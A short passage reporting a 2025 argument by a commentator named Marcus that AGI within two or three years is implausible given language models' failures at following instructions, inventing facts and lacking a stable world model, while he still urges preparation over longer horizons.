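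In the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that forecasts of AGI in two or three years "don't even pass the sniff test", because language models still failed at simple instructions, invented facts and lacked a stable picture of the world. He found it impossible to believe that anyone would solve all of these problems in 24 to 36 months, a period that ends in the summer of 2028. If somebody does build AGI by then, the people he accuses of overselling it will have been right about the timing, though they may still have helped to speed it up. If nobody does, he would still be concerned, since he wrote that even 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time to prepare.
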